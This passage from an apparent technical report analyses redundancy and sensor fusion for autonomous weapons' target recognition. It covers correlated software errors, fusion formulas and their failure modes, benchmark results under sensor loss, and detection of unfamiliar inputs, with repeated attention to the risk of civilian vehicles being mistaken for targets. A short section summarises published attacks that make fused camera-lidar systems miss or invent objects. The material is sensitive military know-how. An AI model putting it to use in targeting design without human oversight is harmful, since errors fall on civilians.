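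The choice of rule matters most where civilian vehicles far outnumber targets. In a district with 1,000 civilian vehicles and 10 tanks, a weapon that assessed every vehicle once would accept about 98 civilian vehicles and 10 tanks as targets under the "either" rule. With the same two sensors, it would accept two or three civilian vehicles and eight tanks under the "both" rule.

If the errors aren't independent, the table understates the error rate. When both recognisers accept exactly the same civilian vehicles, requiring them to agree leaves the error rate at 5%. The true rate for most pairs is presumably between 0.25% and 5%.

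Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, propose a way to measure this overlap. They calculate the share of detections that at least one detector gets right ("coverage") and the share that all of them get right ("certainty"). The system's reliability must lie between these two figures, whether the rule accepts an object when any detector reports it, when a majority do or only when all do. For example, suppose two detectors each get 90 of 100 objects right. If they have no mistakes in common, coverage is 100% and certainty is 80%, so a good rule could make the system more reliable than either detector alone. If they make the same ten mistakes, both figures are 90% and the second detector adds nothing.

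Coverage is an upper limit, though, and no simple vote is guaranteed to reach it, because the voting rule would have to pick the right detector in every disagreement without knowing the answer. Nagao and Machida demonstrated their measures in a driving simulator, where the true position of every object is known. To apply them to a weapon, an army would need labelled images from realistic conditions.

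### Do separately built programs make the same mistakes?

Spare hardware works well against failures caused by wear. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that physical parts tend to wear out independently, but that design faults in different programs cannot be assumed to be independent. Some engineers hoped that programs written by separate teams would have different faults.

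Knight and Leveson tested that hope with 27 programs that used simulated radar reflections to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Students at two American universities wrote the programs to one specification, without discussing the work with each other. After passing 200 acceptance tests, every program ran on the same million random cases, and the researchers compared its output with that of a well-tested reference program.

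Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 of the tests, more than one program failed. Given the individual failure rates, there would have been only about 127 such tests if failures were independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Their tables also imply that using different programs helped a great deal. An average program failed about 700 times in the million tests, while an average pair failed on the same test about 13 times. That is about 50 times less often than a single program, though about 36 times more often than independence would predict. The count of shared failures slightly overstates the problem, because each program had to produce 241 results per test, and two programs could fail on the same test with different wrong answers, which a comparison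 would reveal.

The shared faults came from hard parts of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180° as well as zero. Programs from both universities shared faults, and so did the one by the most experienced real-time programmer, so choosing teams with different backgrounds would probably not have prevented the shared faults.

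The experiment covered one problem and fairly short programs, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for others. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had described it inaccurately. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued more generally in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can show that separate programs fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs. A designer who assumes independence therefore cannot confirm it by experiment.

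Learned models may also share mistakes because developers often train them on similar data. Most of the recent evidence concerns language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. On another set the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more, but more accurate models also shared more errors, even when their company and design differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and suggests that changing the architecture may not be enough to avoid it.

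*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) similarly reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading language models on 568 forecasting questions. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

Models could also agree on wrong answers for reasons other than shared training data. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and if the answer key contains a mistake, two good models will agree on the "wrong" answer. Language models are also very different from a program that looks for tanks. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) is closer because it includes image classifiers trained on the same set of small photographs, and it too finds that similar algorithms lead to similar errors. The overlap could well be worse for weapons, because labelled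 military images are scarce and two suppliers may train on the same ones. A buyer who wants independent recognisers should ask about the training data before asking who wrote the code.

### What disengagements say about spare hardware

Self-driving cars give some evidence of how often spare parts would help. Companies that test them in California must report disengagements, in which the system stops driving and a person takes over. Fu and colleagues classified more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021. They separated faults, such as a crashed program or a broken part, from "functional insufficiencies", in which everything works as built but the sensors or algorithms are not good enough for the situation. Insufficiencies caused five times as many disengagements as faults.

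About one in six of the disengagements with one of these two causes came from a fault. Identical spares for every component could have prevented at most that sixth, because a spare camera running the same software has the same insufficiency.

The ratio is less precise than it looks. Fu and colleagues say the companies' descriptions are often ambiguous, and the ratio counts disengagements rather than crashes. Self-driving cars also already carry backups for many faults, and a fault that a backup absorbs may never lead to a disengagement. The low share of faults may therefore be partly due to working spare hardware, so it would be a poor reason to remove any.

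Fu and colleagues ran three driving systems through the same simulated crossroads scenes to test whether different channels could compensate for each other's failures. The most capable, Baidu's Apollo, detected a fast cyclist only after the bicycle had crossed the car's path. Autoware.Auto, in a version meant for parking, tracked the cyclist earlier. A weaker channel can therefore detect an object while the best one is still missing it. The test covered only eleven scenarios, all in clear weather, and none of the systems steered the car.

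Plain majority voting works poorly with such different channels, because two sound channels may plan different routes around the same obstacle and never match. Fu and colleagues propose software that estimates which channel is least likely to be wrong at each moment and gives that channel control. This could use more of the available coverage than voting does, but safety would then depend on the selection software, which the researchers had not yet evaluated in simulations or road tests.

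### Navigation when satellite signals are jammed

A second satellite navigation receiver on a drone can fail from the same cause as the first. The signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out for both receivers at once. Forged signals are worse because both receivers can report the same false position, and their agreement makes it look correct.

A useful backup has to find its position in some other way. According to Fu and colleagues, self-driving cars locate themselves using inertial sensors, lidar and cameras as well as satellite receivers. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and software adds up the measurements to work out how far the vehicle has moved. They need no outside signal, so jamming does not affect them, but small errors accumulate. A constant error a in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½at²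 after t seconds. With an error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, a drone's estimated position would be off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten.

A camera can correct this drift by matching the ground below to stored images. This works poorly over open water, fresh snow or cloud, and heavy shelling can make the stored images out of date. The two methods complement each other because they fail for different reasons. The inertial sensors can guide the drone across a lake, and the camera can correct its estimated position on the far shore.

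Navigation errors affect targeting as well as reaching the target area. If a commander permits attacks only inside a certain area, and the drone's estimate of its own position is off by 1.8 kilometres, the area it searches will be off by 1.8 kilometres too. Even perfect target recognition would not reveal the error, so the drone could attack a real tank outside the permitted area, perhaps beside a village.

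### Weight, power and price on small drones

A large ship can carry several radars, but a small drone has a tight weight limit. Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues write in *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (2026) that protecting each layer of hardware and software separately takes so much power, chip area and time that it is infeasible for most embedded systems, the small computers built into machines. They suggest spreading the protection across layers so that the hardware needs less of it.

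A second sensor can shorten a drone's flight time and reduce the number of drones a budget buys. Suppose a 2 kg drone needs 200 watts to hover. Adding an infrared camera and processor that weigh 100 grams and draw 10 watts makes it 5% heavier. With the same rotors, hovering power rises roughly with weight to the power of 1.5, so the drone needs about 215 watts to hover and 225 in total. The same battery lasts about 11% less time. If the additions also raise the price by half, the same budget buys a third fewer drones, and each attack destroys the extra sensor along with the drone.

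A force might prefer two cheap drones to one with two sensors. This redundancy works well against jammed motors or missed targets. But if each drone attacks whatever it recognises, the pair follows the "either suffices" rule from the table, and the chance that at least one attacks a given civilian vehicle rises from 5% to 9.75%. To get the protection of the "both" rule, the drones would have to confirm targets with each other by radio, and an enemy who jams satellite signals will probably jam that link too.

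### Does redundancy cause accidents?

UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents* (2016) raises an objection besides cost: redundancy can itself cause accidents, because added parts can interact in ways nobody planned. The researchers cite autopilots that worked correctly but contributed to accidents because the pilots misunderstood them. People may also take more risks when they believe a backup will save them. The researchers have the same doubt about the proposal to make a human operator the backup for an autonomous weapon, since an operator who cannot see what the machine is doing cannot correct it.

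This argument draws on normal accidents theory, which holds that serious accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly. UNIDIR compares that theory with high reliability theory, whose supporters think that good design and organisation can prevent such accidents and that overlapping parts can make a reliable system out of unreliable ones.

Knight and Leveson accept that extra components can lower a system's reliability, and they mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triple system. Their partial answer is that designers of critical hardware, besides adding copies, search for common failure modes and change the design to remove them or make them rarer.

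The calculation can also include the added complexity. Suppose the unit that compares two independent sensors fails 1 time in 1,000, and that its failure lets a wrong reading through. The pair's failure rate then rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. This removes most of the hundredfold improvement over a single sensor that fails 1 time in 100, but the pair still fails only about one-ninth as often. On hardware, the engineers have the stronger argument, provided that somebody has looked for causes that could make both sensors fail.

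UNIDIR's point about oversight is harder to answer, and the Lufthansa flight supports it. The crew found no procedure in their handbook that fitted. The aircraft's fault display pointed to the third angle-of-attack sensor, which was working correctly, and technicians on the ground first suggested switching off the unit that processed its data. The crew did so, nothing changed, and they switched it back on. The technicians later suspected that the other two sensors had frozen, and when the crew switched off the unit for one of them, the aircraft flew normally again. By then 55 minutes had passed since the computers first pushed the nose down, whereas the operator of a weapon that has begun its attack might have a few seconds.

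## How does sensor fusion work, and when does it mislead?

Voting counts only each sensor's final answer, while sensor fusion can also weigh one sensor's evidence against another's or merge the readings before any software interprets them. The combined estimate is usually better than either sensor's alone, but it is sometimes worse, and the reported confidence may not drop when that happens.

### Three stages at which to combine data

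Engineers traditionally distinguish early, mid and late fusion, as Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues explain in *MultiCorrupt* (2024), a benchmark for self-driving cars.

Early fusion merges raw or nearly raw data. For example, software can attach the matching camera pixel to each point in a lidar scan. This keeps almost everything the sensors recorded, including faint signals that mean little separately. But the two recordings have to line up closely, and a fault in either corrupts the merged data from the start.

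Mid fusion merges features, which are the lists of numbers a neural network produces when it condenses an image or scan. By this stage the network has discarded much of the noise, but it can still connect a faint outline with a faint warm patch in the same place. However, engineers cannot easily interpret the features, and a network trained on two good sensors may come to depend on both.

In late fusion, each sensor has its own recogniser, and software combines the recognisers' labels and scores. Each recogniser can work alone, and an investigator can look up what each one reported. Late fusion also needs less exact alignment, according to *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026), which uses it in a drone-mounted system with three kinds of camera. But late fusion loses weak evidence. If each recogniser reports only scores above 50%, and a tank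 under a net scores 40% on both the camera and the infrared sensor, the software has nothing to combine, even though two weak signs in the same place may be good evidence.

Alignment matters more at long range. If a camera points one degree away from where the software assumes, its picture is about half a metre out of place at 30 metres, a typical distance in traffic. At 500 metres it is out by almost 9 metres, enough to place a tank's heat signature on the car parked next to it. Timing errors have a similar effect. If one image lags the other by a fifth of a second, a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second moves 3 metres between them.

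### What each kind of sensor misses

A visible-light camera records texture, colour and markings, but it depends on external light, according to *Small Target Detection Based on Mask-Enhanced Attention Fusion* (2026). In heavy fog it often fails to capture the target. An infrared sensor measures heat, so it works in the dark. But it misses surface texture, and a vehicle parked for hours with its engine off may be about as warm as the ground around it and so hard to pick out.

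Radar sends out its own radio waves, so it works day and night. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of military target recognition, also lists long range as an advantage. But radar images don't show colour or painted markings, and many metal objects return strong echoes whether or not they are weapons.

These gaps differ, which is the main reason to combine the sensors. But some information comes from only one of them. A red cross painted on an ambulance may be clear to a visible-light camera in daylight but invisible to infrared and radar. At night, a fused system could still detect the vehicle well but be unable to identify it as protected.

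Several fielded weapons carry more than one kind of sensor. The StormBreaker, an American glide bomb, has a radar, an infrared imager and a sensor that homes in on a laser spot. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, says the radar is for tracking targets through bad weather and the infrared imager is for telling them apart. Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell releases two submunitions that descend by parachute and search the ground for armoured vehicles with infrared and radar sensors. Nobody authorises the individual attack after firing, so the shell meets the task-based definition of an autonomous weapon. Manufacturers advertise the sensors but seldom explain how the software handles conflicting readings.

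### Averaging two measurements

When two sensors measure the same quantity, the standard method is a weighted average in which the more precise reading counts for more. The weight of a reading is one divided by its variance, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation, which describes the typical size of the error. For readings x₁ and x₂ with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂:

fused reading = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

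fused standard deviation = √[1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)]

Suppose a radar measures the distance to a vehicle as 1,000 metres, with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and a camera measures it as 1,040 metres, with a standard deviation of 20 metres. The weights are 1/100 and 1/400, so the radar counts four times as much as the camera. The fused distance is 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 1,040, or 1,008 metres, and its standard deviation is 8.9 metres, slightly lower than the radar's.

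Suppose the camera instead puts the vehicle at 1,200 metres. The fused distance becomes 1,040 metres, but the standard deviation is still 8.9 metres because the second formula does not use the readings. One of the sensors is almost certainly wrong, and the fused output does not show it.

A separate consistency check can catch this. If both sensors are healthy and their errors are independent, the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(10² + 20²), or 22.4 metres. A gap of 40 metres or more (1.8 standard deviations) would happen about 7% of the time if the errors follow a bell curve. A gap of 200 metres or more (almost nine standard deviations) would practically never happen.

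A common threshold is three standard deviations, here 67 metres. Readings from healthy sensors would differ by more than that about once in 370 comparisons, which at ten comparisons a second means a false alarm every 37 seconds. An engineer might therefore require several large gaps in a row before the system reacts, but this also slows its response to a real fault.

An error below the threshold still affects the fused distance. When the gap between the sensors is just under 67 metres, the fused distance is off by 13 metres if only the camera is wrong and by 54 metres if only the radar is wrong, because the formula gives the radar more weight. The check also can't detect an error when both sensors make the same mistake.

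To follow a moving target, engineers often use a Kalman filter, which at each moment takes this kind of average of the new reading and the position predicted from earlier readings. The prediction lets the filter bridge a short gap in the data and reject a wild reading. But if the filter has settled on a wrong track with a small stated error, it may reject correct readings, much as the Lufthansa aircraft's computers rejected the one working vane.

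All this assumes that the standard deviations are right. A camera's error grows in fog, so a fixed standard deviation gives a foggy picture too much weight. Some researchers therefore train a network to estimate each source's reliability from the data. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) tested such a method on medical records. When the researchers corrupted the laboratory results, the reliability score fell from 0.37 to 0.11, as it should. With heart recordings, the score fell from 0.45 to 0.36 under moderate corruption. Under severe corruption it rose to 0.51, higher than before the corruption, although the predictions had become less accurate.

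### Combining evidence about what an object is

A target's identity is not a quantity that software can average. The standard tool here is Bayes' rule, which updates a starting probability with each piece of evidence. It is simplest with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after = odds before × camera's evidence ratio × infrared sensor's evidence ratio

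An evidence ratio is how many times more often military vehicles produce a given reading than civilian vehicles do. Suppose 1% of the vehicles in a district are military, so the starting odds are 1 to 99. The camera reading has a ratio of 20 and the infrared reading has a ratio of 10. Multiplying the starting odds by both ratios gives 200 to 99, or a 67% probability that the vehicle is military.

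In a group of 10,000 vehicles, 100 are military. If the camera reading occurs with 80% of the military vehicles and 4% of the civilian ones, 80 military and 396 civilian vehicles produce it. If the infrared reading then occurs with 80% of those military vehicles and 8% of those civilian ones, 64 military and about 32 civilian vehicles produce both readings. About a third of the vehicles that produce both are civilian, even though each reading is strong evidence that a vehicle is military.

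The multiplication is valid only if the sensors' errors are independent. If the infrared reading repeats the camera's, for example because the shape of a roof rack misleads both recognisers, it adds no evidence. The odds are then 20 to 99, a probability of 17%, but software that assumes independence still gives 67%. Operators can also wrongly assume independence, as they may have done with the two Patriot reports in April 2003.

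The starting probability matters just as much, and the sensors do not supply it. With the same two readings, the probability that a vehicle is military is 96% in an area where 10% of vehicles are military, and 17% where 0.1% are. A network can absorb a starting probability from its training data. If developers trained it on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, its 95% confidence corresponds to an evidence ratio of about 19. In a district where 1% of vehicles are military, the true probability would then be about 16%. The software therefore needs a realistic estimate of civilian traffic, which can change within hours when people flee a town.

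### When the evidence conflicts

Bayes' rule requires a probability for every possibility, even when a sensor has recorded almost nothing. Dempster-Shafer theory lets a source leave part of its belief uncommitted. Suppose an infrared sensor assigns 0.6 to "tank" and the remaining 0.4 to "tank or truck", the portion that does not distinguish between them. A radar assigns 0.5 to "tank" and 0.5 to "tank or truck". Dempster's rule multiplies each belief from one source by each belief from the other and assigns the product to the possibilities they share. "Tank or truck" therefore receives 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, and "tank" receives the other 0.8.

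If two beliefs have nothing in common, such as "tank" and "bus", their product counts as conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest to total 1. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that this can give very bad results. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* gives his example with three abstract options, which are replaced with vehicles in the table below.

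| | Tractor | Bus | Missile launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Radar | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both sensors indicate that the object is probably civilian, yet the fused result is a missile launcher with complete certainty. A launcher is the only possibility to which both sensors assign any belief, and multiplying those beliefs gives 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The rule discards the other 0.99 as conflict and scales the 0.01 up to 1.

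Bayes' rule gives the same answer as Dempster's rule in Zadeh's example if the three options start out equally likely, although the example is often presented as a flaw in Dempster's rule. *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Neutrosophy, Neutrosophic Logic, Neutrosophic Set* explains that the two rules coincide in such cases. Much of the trouble comes from the zeros. The camera's zero for a bus rules it out completely, and no later evidence can change that. If each zero becomes 0.01 and each 0.9 becomes 0.89, the launcher's probability drops from 100% to 36%. No real camera justifies a zero, so designers should not let their software produce one.

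Defenders of Dempster's rule have several answers. One is to discount each source, moving part of its belief to "don't know". If both sensors' beliefs are discounted by 10%, the rule gives 13% to the launcher and 41% each to the tractor and the bus. Another answer, which *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) attributes to Philippe Smets, is to keep the conflict in the result instead of scaling it away, because the object may not be on the list, as could well be the case for a combine harvester in a war zone.

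*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that the two sources can be equally reliable, and that no theory can predict when the rule's result can be trusted. The paper promotes its own rule, so its criticism may be biased. Other rules show the conflict between sources in their results. One of them, applied to Zadeh's numbers, assigns 0.01 to the launcher and the remaining 0.99 to "any of the three".

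For a weapon, the choice of rule probably matters less than how the designer uses the conflict value, which is 0.99 in Zadeh's example. Each method can calculate this value before producing an answer. Treating a high value as an alarm avoids Zadeh's result under any of the rules, but if the designer discards it, several of them may give a confident wrong answer.

### Fusion networks when a sensor fails

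Recent systems for self-driving cars usually fuse sensor data with a neural network trained on data from both sensors, instead of a formula written by engineers. Most public tests use nuScenes, which has 1,000 short driving scenes from Boston and Singapore recorded with six cameras and a lidar. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and reports fewer false ones.

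Fusion generally helps when both sensors are working. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) reports scores of 37.0 for the best camera-only detector, 65.1 for the best lidar-only detector and 64.5 to 71.1 for the fused detectors. The best fused detector therefore scores 6 points above the best lidar-only detector, and the weakest scores slightly below it.

Removing a sensor can lower a detector's performance by much more than the lost information would explain. In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) tested BEVFusion, a well-known detector that combines cameras and lidar. It scored 66.9 with both sensors, 56.4 with lidar only and 1.1 with cameras only. Other detectors score in the thirties with cameras alone, so the images still contained useful information, but BEVFusion had not learned to use it without lidar.

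Essl and colleagues changed the training to include lidar alone and cameras alone as well as both together. The camera-only score rose to 20.0 and the lidar-only score to 64.5, with no loss when both sensors worked. UniBEV, an older design, scored higher with cameras only, at 35.0, but lower with both sensors. This kind of training takes little extra effort and is clearly worth doing, though neither design made the vehicle safe without lidar.

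Training with missing data is not always enough. In *UP-Fuse*, Mohan, Drews and colleagues (2026) compared four systems that label every point in a lidar scan. They retrained all four with simulated camera failures, then tested them without the camera. The scores below are for panoptic quality, which also runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a system labels a whole scene and separates the objects in it.

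| System | Version built for lidar alone | Fused, both sensors working | Fused, camera removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panoptic-FusionNet | 72.7 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| LCPS | 72.9 | 79.3 | 68.7 |
| IAL | 77.0 | 80.1 | 72.4 |
| UP-Fuse | 74.9 | 80.7 | 73.7 |

After losing its camera, each fused system did worse than a lidar-only version of the same system. Three of them scored 4 to 5 points lower. UP-Fuse scored only 1.2 points lower, because it includes a small network that estimates how unstable the camera's features are and reduces their influence accordingly. UP-Fuse's designers ran these tests, so independent tests would be welcome. In *Perception Beyond the Visible*, Mohan (2026) calls the harm from a corrupted sensor a recurring failure, with drops of 5 to 16 points in leading systems.

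Sensors can also drop out together. In *ModalPatch*, Li, Ma and Li (2026) blanked each of two sensors independently at random, so with a 30% chance of blanking, both are missing 9% of the time. The CMT detector's score fell from 70.1 to 60.5 when each sensor was missing 10% of the time, to 42.9 at 30% and to 27.2 at 50%. An add-on that predicts the missing data from the last six moments raised the three reduced scores to 68.0, 58.8 and 44.2.

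This kind of memory suits short interruptions. In a longer one, the add-on has to base its predictions on earlier predictions, so errors can build up. A prediction also contains no new evidence about the target. It might keep a munition pointed at a truck hidden by smoke for half a second, but it cannot reveal that children have walked up to the truck in the meantime.

### Degraded and misaligned sensors

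A degraded sensor is a harder problem than a dead one because it keeps sending data that look valid. MultiCorrupt (Beemelmanns et al.) tested five leading detectors on nuScenes recordings corrupted in ten ways, each at three levels of severity. The detectors kept between 80% and 87% of their normal score on average. Missing camera images had little effect on most of them, but thinning out the lidar scan cut scores to between 63% and 79% of normal, and misaligning the sensors cut them to between 69% and 81%.

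The losses depended on the detector's design. CMT, which was trained with missing sensors, lost the least. SparseFusion, which runs separate branches for camera and lidar before combining them, came second. A detector that mixed the two closely at an early stage came last, keeping only 58% of its score in fog.

*MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) added faults to the camera and lidar at the same time. Six detectors kept between 55% and 67% of their normal score on average. Is-Fusion, which had the best normal score, kept 62%, while CMT started slightly lower and kept 67%, so a buyer who compares only normal scores could pick the less robust product. A failed camera or an incomplete lidar scan had little effect alone, but the two together seriously reduced performance.

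In the fog tests, the detectors performed about equally well at visibilities of 300 and 150 metres, but their scores dropped sharply at 50 metres. A successful trial in light fog is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work in thick fog.

Newer designs do better in simulated bad weather. SARFusion, the detector from Zhao and colleagues, has a camera branch, a lidar branch and a fused branch, and chooses one of them for each object. In fog it scored 69.2, against 61.4 for the next best fused detector and 43.8 for a lidar-only one. In snow the two camera-only detectors scored only 2.0 and 5.1, while the lidar-only detector scored 55.9. Most of the fused detectors still beat lidar alone in snow, with scores of up to 64.8, but one scored lower, at 52.7.

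Choosing between branches was essential. When Zhao and colleagues gave the detector three branches but no way to choose between them, its score in clear weather fell from 70.7 to 52.4.

Mohan and colleagues tested a natural change by training the four systems on 630 daytime scenes and testing them on 15 night scenes. The lidar worked as well at night, but three of the fused systems scored 2 to 3 points below their lidar-only versions because the networks had learned from the daytime scenes to rely on the camera images. The fourth, UP-Fuse, matched its lidar-only version. Fifteen scenes is a small sample, but the result fits the pattern of the simulated tests. When the researchers rotated the camera by up to five degrees relative to the lidar, IAL lost 8.3 points and UP-Fuse lost 4.4.

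### Infrared cameras and military vehicles

Small drones are more likely to combine visible light with infrared than with lidar, and the same dependence appears in that pairing. *On Modality Incomplete Infrared-Visible Object Detection* (2025) reports that one detector relied so heavily on infrared that it scored only 28.4 on visible images alone. A redesigned detector scored 37.8 on the same images, so the first had scored roughly a quarter below what those images could support.

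A more recent design, FlexibleFusion, has almost closed the gap on civilian images. In *Residual Optimal Transport-Based Experts Collaboration Towards Modality-Aware Infrared-Visible Object Detection* (2026), another detector's score fell from 78.7 to 35.0 when every pair of images lacked either the infrared or the visible image. FlexibleFusion still scored 76.0. On a second dataset, its score fell only from 98.4 to 95.6. These scores count a detection as correct if it overlaps the true object by about half, which is more lenient than the nuScenes tests, which require an accurate position in three dimensions.

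Software can also generate a substitute infrared image from the visible one. *Missing No More* (2026) proposes a method for missing infrared data but acknowledges that it cannot fully replace the real sensor, because the visible camera often fails to capture the target in heavy fog. The substitute repeats the camera's evidence, so counting it as independent evidence would produce the false 67% from the earlier example.

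Public studies of fusion on military images are rare. In *FDCT*, a project funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, Sami, Hasan and colleagues (2025) trained a fusion network on four sets of paired images. The table shows the percentage of images the network classified correctly.

| Images | Single sensors | Fused |
|---|---|---|
| Ten types of ground vehicle, including tanks | Infrared 98.1, visible 98.7 | 99.3 |
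| Seven classes of ground vehicle, two infrared bands | Mid-wave 84.3, long-wave 91.4 | 94.7 |
| Ships and boats | Infrared 88.0, visible 87.0 | 96.8 |
| Vehicles, boats and planes from the air | Infrared 86.1, visible 82.3 | 98.0 |

Fusion scored higher every time, but the margin is hard to interpret. The single-sensor results come from a standard older network and the fused ones from a new design, so some of the improvement may be due to the better network and not the second sensor. On the two-band infrared images, another fusion method scored 91.3, no better than the long-wave sensor alone. That dataset has only 461 pairs, with a fifth set aside for testing, so the gain of 3 points comes to about three pictures.

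Sami and colleagues also split each dataset at random. The ground-vehicle set contains hundreds of thousands of frames, and neighbouring frames of one vehicle can be almost identical, so a random split may put near-copies of the training images in the test set. That could explain scores of 98% from a single sensor. The researchers did not test what happens when a sensor fails. The paper on camouflaged vehicles lists misalignment and lost sensors as practical problems that existing camouflage-detection systems have not solved.

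### Deceiving a fused system

Fusion makes deception harder when the deceiver has to fake matching evidence for every sensor. Suppose a plywood tank gives a camera reading with an evidence ratio of 20, but the infrared sensor detects a cold hull, which is ten times as common among other objects as among tanks. The combined ratio is 20 × 0.1, or 2. If 1% of the objects in the area are tanks, the probability that this object is a tank is about 2%. But a real tank with a cold engine would produce the same readings, so a weapon that rejects the decoy will also miss some parked tanks.

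Research on self-driving cars shows that an extra sensor does not guarantee reliable detection. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) demonstrated physical objects that systems fusing the two sensors failed to detect. Hallyburton and colleagues reported in 2022 that camera-lidar fusion withstood known ways of deceiving lidar, but not an attack designed to defeat fusion. That attack also evaded existing defences because the data from the two sensors remained consistent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on self-driving perception, still describes the threat to multi-sensor fusion as emerging.

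A car that fails to detect an obstacle may hit it, but a munition that fails to detect a tank usually just fails in its task. A munition that mistakes a bus for a tank may kill the passengers. Attacks that create false objects are therefore more dangerous to civilians than attacks that hide real ones, which are the greater worry for the force that bought the weapon.

The robust designs described above are weak evidence that sensor fusion can resist deception. Their developers trained and tested them on fog, noise, darkness and missing data, not on inputs an opponent had chosen to mislead the network. Sami and colleagues included a component they expected to help against hostile manipulation, but their experiments measured accuracy on ordinary images. Consistency checks are a sensible defence against crude deception of one sensor, but they cannot expose a false scene on which all the sensors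 agree.

### When does fusion beat the best single sensor?

Fusion helps most clearly when the sensors are well aligned, fail for different reasons and are about equally good. The ship and aerial-image examples fit this description. Their single sensors scored within 4 points of each other, and fusion brought large gains. If one sensor is much better than the other, the gain shrinks and can turn into a loss. In a medical example from *When Fusion Fails* (2026), a network that combined one sharp scan with two coarse ones scored 0.695, slightly below the 0.703 it reached with the sharp scan alone.

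A poor sensor can still help, however. *Purify-then-Align* (2026) studied how to sense people with several kinds of device. On one dataset, combining a good source with a low-quality one gave worse results than the good source alone. On another, adding radio tags that were right only 55% of the time raised radar's accuracy from 90.0% to 92.2%. The researchers suspect the second group of sensors combined better because they all used radio signals, and they leave open how bad a sensor must be before it does harm.

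Results from Mohan and colleagues give a rough estimate of how reliable a second sensor has to be. LCPS gained 6.4 points from a working camera and lost 4.2 when the camera failed, so on average it beats its lidar-only version if the camera works more than 40% of the time. The threshold is 56% for Panoptic-FusionNet, 60% for IAL and 17% for UP-Fuse. Most cameras easily work that often, so fusion is the better choice for average performance.

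Average performance is a poor guide to performance in an attack, because an enemy can choose when to disrupt the sensors. Smoke, glare and jamming are most likely when a weapon is close to its target, so a system that performs better on average but worse at that point may be the wrong one to buy. One remedy is to carry a single-sensor network as well and switch to it when the other sensor fails. IAL would then score 80.1 with a working camera, and 77.0 instead of 72.4 without one.

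Switching depends on noticing the failure. The network in UP-Fuse that estimates camera instability was very good at recognising a dead camera (a correlation of 0.96 between estimated and actual instability), but less good with fog (0.73) and altered colours (0.64). These subtler faults may also be more harmful. *Diverse via bounded Agreement* (2026) found that, for one type of sensor, partly corrupted data could do more damage than no data.

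## How can a model detect an input unlike its training data?

An ordinary classifier that was never trained on combine harvesters still has to give one a label it was trained on, and its confidence in that label can be high. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits, and its average confidence in the predicted digit was 91% (*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, 2016).

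A network can be very confident about an input unlike its training data, partly because the confidence formula uses an exponential function, which turns small gaps between raw scores into large gaps in confidence. The network's structure also contributes. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied a common type of network whose output is made up of linear pieces. Far enough from the training data in any direction, only one piece remains, so the gap between two raw scores usually keeps growing with distance. If the gap is 1 at some point and grows in proportion to distance, confidence rises from 73% at that point to 88% at twice the distance and over 99.99% at ten times the distance.

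*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding a class that provably outweighs the others when an input is far from the training data. But "far" here means extreme input values, so a harvester in the same field and light as the training tanks may not count as far away.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

The harvester is a new class of object, so every label the model can give it is wrong. If all the training tanks stood in desert, a tank in snow is a known class in new conditions, and the label "tank" may still be right. A picture with a third of its pixels missing is a corrupted reading. The object in it may be ordinary, and a second look or another sensor may be enough to identify it.

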